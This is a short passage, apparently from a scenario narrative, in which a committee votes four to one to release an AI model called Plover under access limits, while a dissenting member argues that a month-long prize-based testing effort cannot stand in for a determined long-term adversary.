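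On day 104, the committee votes four to one for release on two conditions: the weights stay on the company's servers, and access in the first month is limited to 1,000 firms chosen by lottery from those that applied. The fifth member publishes a dissent, arguing that researchers working for a month to win a cash prize are a poor substitute for a group that is committed to a cause and has years to pursue it. The analyst enters the key, and the company's engineers switch Plover on for the first customers.
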